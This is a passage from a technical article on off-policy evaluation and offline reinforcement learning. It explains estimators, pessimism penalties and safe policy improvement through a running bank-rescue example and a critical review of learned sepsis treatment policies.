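The estimator is called doubly robust because it tolerates errors in either the outcome model or the model of past practice, as long as the other is correct. With accurate weights, a good outcome model also reduces the variance, because the weights multiply small prediction errors instead of whole outcomes. The outcome model and the candidate policy should come from different histories than the ones used for the correction. Jiang and Li therefore split the record, fit the model on one part and apply the correction to the other, then swap the parts and average the results. With 30 cases split in half, each model would have only 15 to learn from.

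In Jiang and Li's tests, the method did well but not uniformly. On Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to climb out of a valley within 100 steps, it beat both plain and normalised importance sampling on all four candidate policies, given a suitable split of 5,000 histories. In a sailing simulation, normalised importance sampling did equally well on two of the four. A variant of the method had the lowest error throughout on a simulator fitted to records of a charity's emails to donors, with 22 decisions per history. That variant relies on the model's predictions of how situations change, which Jiang and Li had deliberately made almost perfect, and a ministry could not be sure that its own model was as accurate.

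Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the variance further by normalising the weights in the doubly robust formula, though this added a little bias. *More Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation through Regularized Targeted Learning* (2019) later sought to improve on this weighted version. Thomas and Brunskill also proposed an estimator called MAGIC, which blends the weighted version with a purely model-based estimate in the proportion that seems likely to give the smallest error. In their simulations, its squared error was often orders of magnitude smaller than that of earlier methods. However, the proportion is itself estimated from the data, and would be very uncertain with only 30 histories.

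### Weighting situations instead of histories

Importance sampling can also be applied to situations. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) develops this approach for processes that never end, where ordinary importance sampling can have infinite variance. The method weights each situation by how common it would be under the candidate policy divided by how common it is in the record, and estimates this ratio from the record alone.

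In the loan example, 45% of the recorded banks faced a run, but only 30% would face one under the candidate policy. Each bank with a run therefore gets a weight of $0.30/0.45=0.67$. The choice of a guarantee multiplies this by 2, so every bank with a run and a guarantee gets a weight of 1.33. Ordinary importance sampling instead gives a third of these banks a weight of 4 and the rest a weight of zero.

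The more even weights reduce the variance, but the result is still 74%, which is wrong. *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2022) notes that when situations fall into a limited number of types, some versions of this method are equivalent to building a simple model from the recorded frequencies and working backwards. Both approaches give 74% because they treat all runs as alike.

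### Why the number of decisions sometimes matters and sometimes doesn't

Theorists have proved that evaluating a policy over many decisions can require an enormous number of histories under some assumptions and be barely harder than evaluating a single decision under others.

Jiang and Li derived a limit for processes shaped like a tree, in which every sequence of events leads to its own situation and no two histories meet again. With $n$ histories, the variance of any unbiased estimate is at least

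$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{H+1}\mathbb{E}\big[w_{t-1}^2\,\mathrm{Var}_t(V(s_t))\big],$$

where $w_0=1$ and $\mathrm{Var}_t$ is the uncertainty about the next situation's value, given everything up to that point. Take the coin-toss case with ten decisions, a true success rate of 60%, and all the uncertainty coming after the last decision. The average squared weight is 1,024 and the variance of the outcome is $0.6\times0.4=0.24$. With 30 histories, the standard error is at least

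$$\sqrt{1{,}024\times0.24/30}\approx2.9,$$

or 290 percentage points, on a scale that runs from 0 to 100. With 10,000 histories it is 16 points. A doubly robust estimator with a perfect model reaches this limit exactly, so improving the model beyond that can't help. Biased estimators can have smaller errors, but so can an analyst who always answers 50%.

Jiang and Li also derived a lower limit on the error for processes in which histories can split and later reach the same situation. This limit replaces the weight for the whole sequence of actions with a ratio like the one Liu and colleagues use, which compares how often each policy reaches a situation and takes a given action there. In the best case, both policies reach each final situation equally often, and only the last action needs a weight. The average squared weight is then 2 instead of 1,024, and the limit with 30 histories falls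 to 13 points.

Ren and colleagues showed how far this advantage can go. They assume that the record fully describes each situation, that there are finitely many situations, and that an action in a given situation has the same possible consequences whether it comes early or late in the history. They also require the total reward to be at most 1, which is true if a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The error is then at most about

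$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{K\,d_m}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. $K$ is the number of histories, and $d_m$ is the share of recorded steps that belong to the rarest combination of situation and action. Apart from the logarithmic factors, the number of decisions doesn't appear. They also proved that no estimator can improve on this rate in general.

With ten types of situation and two actions, there are 20 combinations, so $d_m$ is at most 1/20. Ten thousand histories would then give an error of roughly 4.5 points, whether each had ten decisions or a hundred. If the rarest combination made up one recorded step in 1,000, the error would be about 32 points. Having few histories still produces a large error, even though their length no longer adds to it. With 30 histories, the error would be about 82 points even if all 20 combinations were equally common. These figures leave out constants, so they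 are only a rough guide.

### Covering the traits but not the situations

The ministry can describe banks with a few numerical traits and use its record to predict outcomes for combinations of traits it has not observed, but this can fail badly over many decisions. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves that it can fail even if the true value of every policy is a weighted sum of the traits and the record covers every trait as evenly as possible. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows as $(d/2)^H$, where $d$ is the number of traits and $H$ the number of decisions. With eight traits and ten decisions, that is about a million.

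The proof uses an artificial process in which the candidate policy always leads to a situation that the record never contains. That situation's traits are a mixture of recorded traits, so the analyst can in principle work out its value. With eight traits, however, it is worth twice as much as the corresponding recorded situations, and this doubling repeats at every step back from the outcome. After ten steps, a difference of 1/1,024 in the average final result becomes a difference of 1 in the policy's value.

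The analyst has to decide whether the candidate policy is worth 0 or 1. Good outcomes make up 50% of the final results in the record if it is worth 0, and 50.05% if it is worth 1. Any estimator needs about a million samples to tell these cases apart, because the record is otherwise identical. If there were only a single decision, a modest number of samples would be enough for an accurate estimate under the same assumptions.

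This is a worst case, and most real processes are probably less difficult. Wang and colleagues identify two conditions that rule it out. The first is that the record is similar enough to what the candidate policy would produce that errors don't multiply much from step to step. The second, *policy completeness*, is that working back one step from any weighted sum of the traits, even one that is a wrong estimate, gives another weighted sum of the traits. The ministry could hardly verify the second condition with 30 cases.

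Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett (2021), in *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, found a similar obstacle for processes that never end, where the required number of samples can grow exponentially with the number of traits. If the record covers the traits slightly less evenly, even infinite data may not identify the policy's value.

### Why strategic decisions rarely qualify

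Long histories are therefore manageable under two assumptions. Different histories must lead to situations that are the same in every way that affects what happens next, and the record must contain the relevant actions in those situations, not just in banks with some of the same traits. A record of engine replacements could meet both if mileage captures everything important about an engine's condition, because thousands of engines reach the same mileage after different histories.

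A bank rescue is much closer to a tree, where histories that split don't rejoin. Depositors remember whether the government kept its last promise, and investors notice which creditors it protected, so a guarantee in the third month may have a different effect from the same guarantee on the first weekend. Similarly, a company that buys its main rival can't later return to a market in which that rival is independent, so its history is unlikely to rejoin that of a company that didn't buy its rival.

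The ministry can choose a cruder description, but it then risks the mistake in the loan example. Ten yes-or-no facts about each bank give 1,024 possible situations and 2,048 combinations of situation and action. Thirty histories of ten decisions contain only 300 steps, so at least 85% of the combinations will be missing. Three facts give only 16 combinations, so each might appear about 19 times, but three facts probably don't capture everything important about a failing bank.

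Qiu and colleagues faced this problem at Uber, which can't observe customers' beliefs and preferences. They note that without a complete description of the situation, the variance of general-purpose estimators, including doubly robust ones, usually grows exponentially with the number of decisions. They therefore estimate only the effect of making late deliveries slightly more or less common. A ministry with enough cases could similarly estimate what would happen if governments gave guarantees slightly more often, but that estimate wouldn't show what would happen if they always gave them.

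### Which estimator to use

The right choice depends on how far the candidate policy departs from past practice and how completely the record describes each situation.

| The record | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate policy differs from past practice in only a few decisions, and enough effective cases remain | Normalised importance sampling, with per-decision weights if results arrive along the way | A few histories dominate the estimate |
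| The same, and there are enough cases to fit a reasonable model | Weighted doubly robust estimator | The correction depends on a few histories |
| There are many decisions, each situation is fully described, and the relevant actions are common in the relevant situations | Fitted Q-evaluation or weighting of situations | A missing detail produces a precise but wrong answer |
| There are many decisions and incomplete descriptions, but the proposed change is small | Estimate of the effect of a small shift | The result doesn't extend to larger changes |
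| There are many decisions and incomplete descriptions, and the proposed change is large | None | Any single figure comes mostly from the model |
| Past practice never took the proposed action in the relevant situations | None, though a range may be possible | The range may be too wide to help |

The ministry should fix its candidate policy and calculate the effective sample size before it looks at the outcomes. If the margin of error is larger than any difference that would affect its decision, it should report that the record can't provide a useful estimate. If there are enough cases, it should compare fitted Q-evaluation with a doubly robust estimate. If the two estimates differ by more than sampling error, this suggests the model is missing something important, though with 30 cases even a large difference could easily be chance.

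Even if the proposed action has no precedent, the policy's success rate can be estimated as a range. Suppose the candidate policy would take an unprecedented action for one bank in five, and the record supports a 70% success rate for the other four. The overall success rate is then between $0.8\times70\%=56\%$, if the unprecedented action always fails, and $56\%+20\%=76\%$, if it always works. When the record covers the candidate policy poorly, Steier recommends reporting intervals instead of point estimates and not deploying the policy until more data are available. A ministry that has to act this weekend cannot wait, but it can avoid presenting a figure from its model as evidence from the record.

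The ministry can also estimate the value of a policy that changes only the first decision: always lending on the first weekend, then letting officials proceed as they have in the past. Only that first decision needs a weight, so if governments chose evenly between lending and not lending, about 15 of the 30 histories remain usable instead of none.

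## Learning a policy that stays within the evidence

So far the ministry has drafted its own policy and estimated its value. It could instead have a program use the record to find the policy with the highest estimated value. The search introduces a new kind of error, because a policy can rank first by luck, especially where there are few cases.

### Why the highest estimate misleads

Suppose a record larger than the ministry's covers 200 failing banks that received an emergency loan and three that merged with a rival. The loans succeeded in 120 cases (60%) and the mergers in all three. A program that picks the action with the highest success rate will recommend mergers. But if mergers have a true success rate of 50%, all three would still succeed with probability $0.5^3=12.5\%$. A real record would probably contain several rare options. With ten of them, each with three cases and a true success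 rate of 50%, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is $1-0.875^{10}=74\%$. The program would then predict that this option succeeds 40 percentage points more often than loans, when it actually succeeds ten points less often.

None of these success rates is biased on its own. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) explains that the error arises because the program uses the same data to estimate how often each action succeeds and to choose among the actions, so it tends to choose actions whose estimates are too high. The paper calls this *spurious correlation*. If the ministry had settled on mergers before it saw the record, its estimate would have been just as noisy, but not too high on average.

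More cases of the common action don't fix this. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) prove that for any record size of 500 cases or more, there are problems where the best action makes up over 90% of the record and choosing the action with the highest average outcome still loses almost 30 points.

Sequences of decisions can make this worse. A program that works backwards through ten decisions uses the highest estimate at each one to evaluate the decision before it, so the errors can build up. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) notes that ordinary reinforcement learning corrects such errors by trying the action and observing the result, which a program limited to a fixed record cannot do.

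### Subtracting a penalty for thin evidence

*Pessimism* means scoring each action by a low estimate of its value wherever the record is thin. Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse a simple version, the *lower confidence bound* rule, which picks the action with the highest value of

$$\hat r(a)-b(a),\qquad b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2k/\delta)}{2N(a)}}.$$

Here $\hat r(a)$ is the action's recorded success rate, $N(a)$ its number of cases, $k$ the number of actions, and $\delta$ the accepted chance that any of the penalties is too small. With two actions and $\delta=5\%$, the penalty is 10.5 points for loans and 85.5 for mergers. Loans score $60-10.5=49.5$ and mergers $100-85.5=14.5$, so the rule picks loans. It would pick mergers instead if the record contained nine of them, all successful.

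The guarantee follows in one line. If every penalty is at least as large as the error in its estimate, then for the chosen action $\hat a$ and any other action $a$,

$$r(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(a)-b(a)\;\ge\;r(a)-2b(a),$$

where $r$ is the true success rate. The middle step holds because the rule chose the highest score. The chosen action is therefore at most $2b(a)$ worse than any alternative, and this margin depends only on how many cases the alternative has. In the example, the choice is at most 21 points worse than loans. For mergers the margin is 171 points, which guarantees nothing.

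So the learned policy does about as well as the best policy that the record covers. If the record covers only past practice well, that may be little better than past practice. Like the worst-case method for hidden confounding, the rule favours common actions. With 25 banks rescued and 5 left to fail, the penalties are 30 and 66 points, so the rule would choose letting banks fail only if that had a success rate about 37 points higher. With 15 of each, the penalties are equal and the rule picks the action with the higher success rate.

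Copying past practice can work better still. If officials independently chose the better of two options 80% of the time, the more common option in 30 cases would have over a 99.9% chance of being the better one, and the analyst could identify it without any outcome data. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that when the best action makes up more than half of the record, the error from copying the most common action shrinks exponentially as the record grows, much faster than in their guarantee for the lower confidence bound. But copying selects the worse option if officials usually chose it, and the ministry is trying to find out whether they did.

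For a sequence of decisions, Jin, Yang and Wang work backwards from the last decision and subtract a penalty at each step. Their policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. This guarantee doesn't require the record to cover bad policies, and they prove for one class of problems that no method can do much better in the worst case. But the bound can be too loose to help. With a penalty of 10 points at each of ten decisions, it would be $2\times10\times10=200$ points on a scale of 100.

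### Conservative Q-learning

Counting cases becomes impractical when a program uses a neural network to estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action in thousands of slightly different situations. Kumar and colleagues instead build pessimism into the objective that the network minimises. One version is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\,Q(s,a)\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big],$$

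where $\mu$ is past practice and $y$ is the usual training target, the immediate reward plus the estimated value of what follows.

The squared term at the end fits the estimates to the record, as ordinary learning does. The logarithm smoothly approximates the highest estimate in a situation, so minimising it lowers the highest estimates. The term with the minus sign raises the estimates of actions that past practice took. The two effects roughly cancel for common actions, but the downward effect is stronger for rare ones. $\alpha$ sets the strength of both effects.

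For the loans and mergers, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(a)=\hat r(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\sigma(a)}{\mu(a)}-1\right),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(a')}}.$$

With $\alpha=0.02$, the estimate for mergers falls from 100% to 41%, while the estimate for loans rises from 60% to 61%. The rise is consistent with the method's guarantee. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, the method doesn't overestimate the value of the policy as a whole, but it may still overestimate individual common actions.

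The formula also shows that the penalty depends on an action's share of the record, not its number of cases, which is a weakness. If the record held 20,000 loans and 300 mergers, all successful, the estimate for mergers would still be 41%, although 300 successes would be overwhelming evidence. The analyst therefore has to reduce $\alpha$ as the record grows, and Kumar and colleagues show that a smaller value is then enough for their guarantee.

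They report that the method scored up to five times as high as earlier ones on many benchmark tasks. But *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the method's performance on two simulated movement tasks fell as the share of random actions in the record grew. This would be expected if the method keeps a policy close to past practice even when that practice is poor.

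### Changing only what has enough cases

*Safe policy improvement* aims more modestly for a policy that is very unlikely to be much worse than past practice. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) gives the slow outcomes of crop management and clinical tests as one motivation.

If past practice took an action in fewer than a minimum number of similar cases, their method keeps that action's probability the same in the new policy and optimises over the other actions. For example, suppose that out of 100 similar banks, governments rescued 60, sold 30 and let 10 fail, and the minimum is 20 cases. The new policy lets a bank fail 10% of the time, as before, and the other 90% of the time it chooses rescue or sale, whichever has the better estimated outcome.

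It seems odd to keep letting one bank in ten fail only because there is little evidence about that choice. A variant allows the policy to take rarely tried actions less often than before, but never more often. Laroche and colleagues could not prove the same guarantee for this variant, but it was even safer in their experiments. For each test, they generated 100,000 random records and compared the average performance of all the learned policies and of the worst 1%. Their methods beat the existing ones on both measures.

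In theory, the method needs a very large number of cases. With 20 types of bank, two options and a tolerated loss of 10 points, the formula that Laroche and colleagues start from gives a minimum of about 17,000 cases for each combination of type and option, even for a single decision. The method also needs the probabilities with which past decision-makers chose each option, and nobody knows these for bank rescues.

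*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) removes the second requirement and reduces the first. Its policy recommends an action only if the action has enough cases in that situation and its estimated value is at least the average under past practice. Situations where at least one action meets both conditions are called *decision points*. In all other situations, the policy returns "defer" and the people in charge decide as they always have. In the same example, the guarantee requires about 670 cases per combination, or about 370 if only two combinations have enough cases to qualify.

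The decision-point method also avoids one kind of excessive caution. Suppose 100 banks were sold and 80 of the sales succeeded, but each sale led to different circumstances. A program that subtracts a penalty at each later step would reject sales because each of those circumstances is rare. The decision-point method counts the 100 sales instead, which are enough to judge the sale itself.

Sharma and colleagues tested their method on a simulated grid with a "careless" expert, who acted perfectly except in a few places, where he usually took the worst action. The method improved the average of the worst outcomes without lowering the overall average. On records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, it was the only tested method with a higher estimated value than the doctors' practice. When it required at least 50 similar cases, it deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time.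 A doctor could realistically review so few changes, but the improvement is an off-policy estimate, and nobody treated patients this way. The method also planned only one decision ahead for these records, and they left longer planning to future work.

With a minimum of 50, the ministry's 30 cases would produce a policy that always defers. If the ministry lowered the minimum to 15 so that both options qualified, the guarantee would be only that the new policy is at most 50 points worse than past practice.

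### Penalising disagreement about hidden confounders

None of these penalties accounts for hidden confounding, which does not shrink with more cases. In the earlier example, where governments rescued mainly severe cases, data on a million banks would shrink the lower confidence bound's penalties to about 0.2 points. The rule would then select letting banks fail, by 62% to 48%, although rescue actually adds ten points.

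*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2024) proposes a penalty for this kind of error. The method trains several models, called *worlds*, that all fit the recorded data. Each includes a hidden factor and models how past practice and outcomes depended on it. The worlds differ in their assumptions about this factor, so their estimates of what a new policy would achieve can also differ. *Delphic uncertainty* is the variance of these estimates, and the method subtracts a multiple of it from each action's value during conservative Q-learning.

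For banks, the worlds can be the two explanations from the severity example, which fit the record equally well. In the first, all banks are alike, and the success rate is 48% for rescue and 62% for failure. In the second, severity is hidden, and the success rate is 60% for rescue and 50% for failure. We can add a third option, a forced sale, which governments chose by a published rule, so its success rate is 55% in both worlds. The averages are 54% for rescue, 56% for failure and 55% for a sale, so an unpenalised learner would let the bank fail. The variance for rescue and failure is $0.06^2=0.0036$, so a penalty multiplier of 10 subtracts 3.6 points from each and nothing from the sale, and the penalised learner chooses the sale.

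Without the sale, both options would have had the same penalty, so it would not have changed the choice. The method can therefore steer a policy towards actions with less confounded evidence only if such actions exist. It also depends on which worlds the analyst trains. If they all leave out the true explanation, they may agree and still be wrong.

Pace and colleagues first used a simulator of sepsis treatment in which the doctors knew whether a patient had diabetes but the record did not show it. The uncertainty was highest for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, which were the only treatment whose effect was confounded by the hidden diabetes. More data did not reduce this uncertainty. As the confounding grew, their policies outperformed ordinary conservative Q-learning and imitation of the doctors by a growing margin.

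They then hid some of the variables in records of more than 33,000 real intensive-care stays so that they could evaluate the policies with the full records.

| Hidden on purpose | Imitating the doctors | Conservative Q-learning | With the delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Surgical status | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| All 14 variables | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

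The penalty helped when the hidden variable had strongly influenced treatment, and made no clear difference otherwise. These results are estimates with margins of about one point, and they can't account for factors the hospital never recorded. Six clinicians who compared the policies on simulated patients also favoured the new method under confounding. Pace and colleagues acknowledge that they tested it only in medical settings.

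### Can a cautious learner ever improve on the past?

A ministry that follows these rules will mostly do what governments did before, so a mistake they all made can persist indefinitely. For example, if no government has let a large bank fail, a pessimistic policy will never recommend doing so, and the record will never contain a case that could change the policy.

Jin, Yang and Wang point out that programs that can experiment add a bonus for uncertainty, similar to the penalty that pessimism subtracts, so they try rare actions to learn about them. This works for online adverts, where a bad choice loses a few clicks. A ministry can't let a bank fail to learn what happens, but it can learn more without taking such a risk.

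One is to make small departures from past practice, like the slight change in late deliveries that Qiu and colleagues study. To see why this avoids the explosion of weights over many decisions, suppose governments guaranteed deposits half the time at each of ten decisions, and the new policy would do so 55% of the time. Each decision has a ratio of 1.1 or 0.9, and the weight of a history with $g$ guarantees and $n$ refusals is

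$$1.1^{g}\times0.9^{n}\approx1+0.1\,(g-n).$$

With seven guarantees and three refusals, the exact weight is 1.42 and the approximate weight is 1.4. The approximation adds the ratios instead of multiplying them, so no single history dominates.

But a small change has a small effect. With 30 histories and a success rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error on the estimated effect of this shift is about 5.5 points. If each guarantee adds two points to the chance of success, the shift adds only $10\times0.05\times2=1$ point. The approach suits a company with thousands of customers, which can measure the effect, move a little in the better direction, and measure again.

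Another way is to choose at random when two options seem nearly equal. If the ministry is confident that they differ by no more than 2 points, a coin toss does at most 1 point worse on average than always picking the better one. If a crisis costs 200 billion, that is an average loss of at most 2 billion. The record gains a case in which each option had a known probability of being chosen and there was no hidden reason for the choice. But a minister would probably find it hard to defend deciding a bank's fate by coin toss, and one such case provides almost no information by itself.

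### When the decision happens only once

Neither of these approaches helps a ministry that will decide only once. It can't make a single yes-or-no decision 5% more often, and if it decided by coin toss, only other governments could use any lessons. It could still randomise smaller choices within the rescue, such as which of the bank's 200 branches to sell first, but that would only show how to sell branches, not whether to rescue banks.

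Officials can record their reasons even for a decision they make only once, and doing so takes little effort. If they write down what they privately know about the bank's losses, later analysts can adjust for what would otherwise be a hidden confounder. Officials should also note how close the decision was and what would have changed it. Close decisions are the most useful for comparison, because small accidents may have settled them and analysts can look for similar banks that received the opposite decision. These records will help future ministries if officials write candidly, which they may not do if they expect publication.

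Of these approaches, only staging the commitment can improve the decision itself. Suppose a full rescue gains 20 billion if the bank is basically sound and loses 30 billion if it is not, and the ministry thinks the two are equally likely. Committing now loses $0.5\times20-0.5\times30=-5$ billion on average, so the ministry would do better to let the bank fail. But it could first lend for a month at a cost of 2 billion and watch whether depositors return. If this sign is right 80% of the time, whether the bank is sound or not, it will be favourable half the time, and the ministry would then go ahead. The average gain is

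$$0.5\,(0.8\times20-0.2\times30)-2=3\text{ billion}.$$

The ministry can learn from the month without any similar past cases, but it needs some basis for the 80%. If the sign were right only 70% of the time, the average gain would fall to 0.5 billion, and at 65% the ministry would lose money. The sign is a surrogate, so it could also mislead if depositors return only because they expect a full rescue.

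Staging also requires a first step that the ministry can reverse. A company can often try a new strategy in one country before committing to it everywhere. A temporary loan to a bank is harder to reverse, because depositors who hear that support may end in a month have a reason to withdraw their money now. If the loan caused a run, the ministry would have spent 2 billion and caused a worse failure than the one it was trying to assess.

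## Testing the claims on sepsis and stroke records

Hospital records are a favourable test for these methods. An intensive-care database can hold records of thousands of patients with the same condition, staff record most treatments as they give them, and researchers usually know the outcome within months. Several studies have concluded that a policy learned from such records would beat doctors' decisions, and *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) cites claimed improvements of 10–32%. Other researchers have since checked how far to trust such estimates, mostly using records of sepsis and, in Rhee's case, stroke.

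### The AI Clinician

The best-known of these policies is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for adults with sepsis. Each patient history runs from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after, in four-hour steps, so it contains up to 18 decisions. At each step the program picks one of five dose levels for each treatment, for 25 possible actions.

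The program sorted patients' measurements into clusters and treated everyone in a cluster as in the same situation. The outcome was death within 90 days. Komorowski and colleagues estimated the policy's value with normalised importance sampling, and reported better survival under it than under the doctors' decisions.

With 25 possible actions at each of 18 steps, there are $25^{18}$, or about $10^{25}$, possible treatment sequences. The estimate therefore depends on the few patients whose doctors happened to treat them roughly as the program would have.

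The AI Clinician paper shares three authors with the 2019 guidelines by Gottesman and colleagues, which include the sepsis evaluation with an effective sample of a few dozen. According to the guidelines, patients whose treatment matched the policy also tend to differ from the rest. For example, a policy that rarely gives vasopressors will mostly match patients who never needed them. Weights correct for this only if the analyst knows how likely each treatment was.

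A badly chosen reward can also do harm. A program rewarded only for reaching a blood-pressure target may learn to give dangerous doses of vasopressors. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice, and less so for discovering new treatments.

### Naive policies that beat the doctors

In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluations on a similar set of sepsis patients, with death in hospital as the outcome. They varied the learning method, the reward and the estimator, and included five naive policies, one of which chose at random. Experienced doctors should do better than these policies, so an estimator that ranks a naive policy above the doctors is probably wrong.

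One reward used NEWS2, an early-warning score for patients whose condition is getting worse. The doctors' actual average on this reward was −4.39, where higher is better. Normalised importance sampling estimated −3.79 for the best learned policy and −3.78 for one of the naive policies, so the learned policy's apparent improvement over the doctors was no larger than a naive policy's.

The doubly robust estimator did even worse. It scored all ten policies between −1.55 and −0.14, far above the doctors. One of the ten came from a program trained to imitate the doctors, and it scored −0.36. An imitation should perform about as well as the doctors, so its higher score is much more likely to come from estimator error than from a real improvement.

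Luo and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the model of past treatment decisions. Its errors were largest for treatments to which it assigned low probability, and importance sampling gives those cases the most weight. When the reward depended heavily on survival, the outcome model was also least accurate where it predicted the best results.

The best policy also depended on the reward. Ordinary deep Q-learning did best with NEWS2, and conservative Q-learning did best when only survival counted. When the reward used SOFA, a score for organ failure, imitating the doctors won more comparisons than any of the learned policies. A researcher who tried several rewards could therefore find one that favoured almost any of these methods.

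Learned policies looked better for some groups of patients. Among those whose risk fell quickly but unevenly, conservative Q-learning scored −1.9, compared with −3.0 for imitation and −3.4 for the doctors. The benefit could be real, but the estimate comes from the same unreliable methods, and Luo and colleagues compared policies in 12 such groups, so some differences could be due to chance.

### Checking that the weighted groups are alike

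Statisticians who study single treatments often check *covariate balance*. They weight each case by the inverse of its estimated chance of treatment, then compare the treated and untreated groups. If the estimated chances are right, the groups should have the same average age, blood pressure and so on.

In the bank example, governments rescued 40 severe and 10 mild cases. With the correct weights of 1.25 and 5, severe cases make up half of both the rescued group and the abandoned group. Suppose the analyst wrongly estimated the chance of rescue as 60% for severe cases and 40% for mild ones. Severe cases would then make up 73% of the weighted rescued group but 27% of the weighted abandoned group, and the mismatch would show that the estimates were wrong.

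Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to the sepsis problem. They built their own models of past practice because the most similar earlier studies had none. With all 25 actions, the variance of the weighted averages had become unmanageably large by the fourth four-hour step. On test data, weighting made the groups more alike for the first two steps and less alike after that. With only the five fluid doses, the improvement lasted four steps.

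Capping the weights and normalising them are two common ways to reduce the variance, but both gave false reassurance. The groups seemed no less alike than before weighting, but only because the weights no longer had any effect. If each treatment had a 20% chance, a five-step sequence would have a chance of $0.2^5=0.00032$ and a weight of 3,125. An analyst who capped weights at 1,000 would give every such patient the same weight, which amounts to not weighting at all. Normalising caused a similar problem because, after a few steps, hardly any patients shared the same sequence of treatments.

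Spear and colleagues say the failure could mean either that the sepsis studies have a high risk of bias or that the check is too noisy for long sequences. Either way, they argue, nobody can conclude that the studies are statistically sound. Their paper is an unfinished draft with missing cross-references. Their models also predicted doctors' choices only moderately well, so a better model might pass the check for more steps.

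They also present the check as a way to detect hidden confounding, but it can do this only to a limited extent. If the bank record omitted severity, any recorded trait unrelated to severity, such as the bank's age, would balance perfectly, and the estimated effect would still have the wrong sign.

### Two newer sepsis policies

In August 2026, Zhang, Liang and colleagues reported in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* that conservative Q-learning could improve the use of steroids. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated the value of the learned policy at 1.94 and that of the doctors' policy at 1.84, with confidence intervals that did not overlap.

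However, the patient records limit how high the value of the doctors' practice can be. The final reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death. Of the 3,070 patients in the main database, 38.6% died, so the average final reward was $0.614-0.386\approx0.23$. Smaller rewards for better organ function and blood sugar could add at most 0.15 a day, or 1.05 over seven days, so the total value should be no more than about 1.28. The reported value is at least 0.56 higher, while the claimed improvement is only 0.10. There may be an explanation, such as a different scaling of the rewards.

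Zhang and colleagues also found that patients with higher estimated values survived more often. This would be true of any score that is higher for healthier patients, whether or not the policy would help them. The study also excluded patients with fewer than three daily observations, which removed anyone who died within the first two days. Its data therefore can't be used to tell whether the policy would cause or prevent such deaths.

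A second study, OVISS, published by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues in 2025, used records of patients with septic shock, the form of sepsis in which blood pressure falls dangerously low, to learn a policy for when to start vasopressin. Doctors often add this hormone when a first drug, norepinephrine, does not raise blood pressure enough. The study included more than 14,000 patients and tested the policy on three outside data sets. It projected that following the policy would multiply the odds of death by 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 0.91. If 40% of patients die under current practice, about 35% would die under the policy.

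Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, use this study as an example for doctors. They praise its outside data sets and its many sensitivity tests, but they question the reward. It subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for each reduction in norepinephrine, so more than 20 reductions would outweigh a death in a long enough history. The study also compared its policy with simple rules that start vasopressin late by current standards, such as waiting for a norepinephrine dose of 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Some doctors already start at 0.25, and a rule using that threshold would have been a harder test.

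The study reported an *E-value*, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1, the formula is

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio roughly approximates the risk ratio. Here it is $\sqrt{0.81}=0.9$, and inverting it gives 1.11. The E-value is $1.11+\sqrt{1.11\times0.11}\approx1.46$, which matches the figure Murray and colleagues quote. A hidden factor linked to both the treatment and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 could account for the whole benefit. At the weaker end of the interval, an odds ratio of 0.91, a risk ratio of about 1.27 would be enough.

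Whether this is reassuring depends on what the record omits. Murray and colleagues list antibiotics, bacterial culture results, control of the source of infection and the use of other vasopressors as omissions. It seems quite possible that one of these, or several together, had an effect of that size. The three outside data sets don't rule this out, because doctors in other hospitals probably respond to the same unrecorded facts.

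Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The OVISS projection shows a larger benefit, but the trials do not contradict it, because they mostly tested whether to give the drug, while OVISS studied when to give it.

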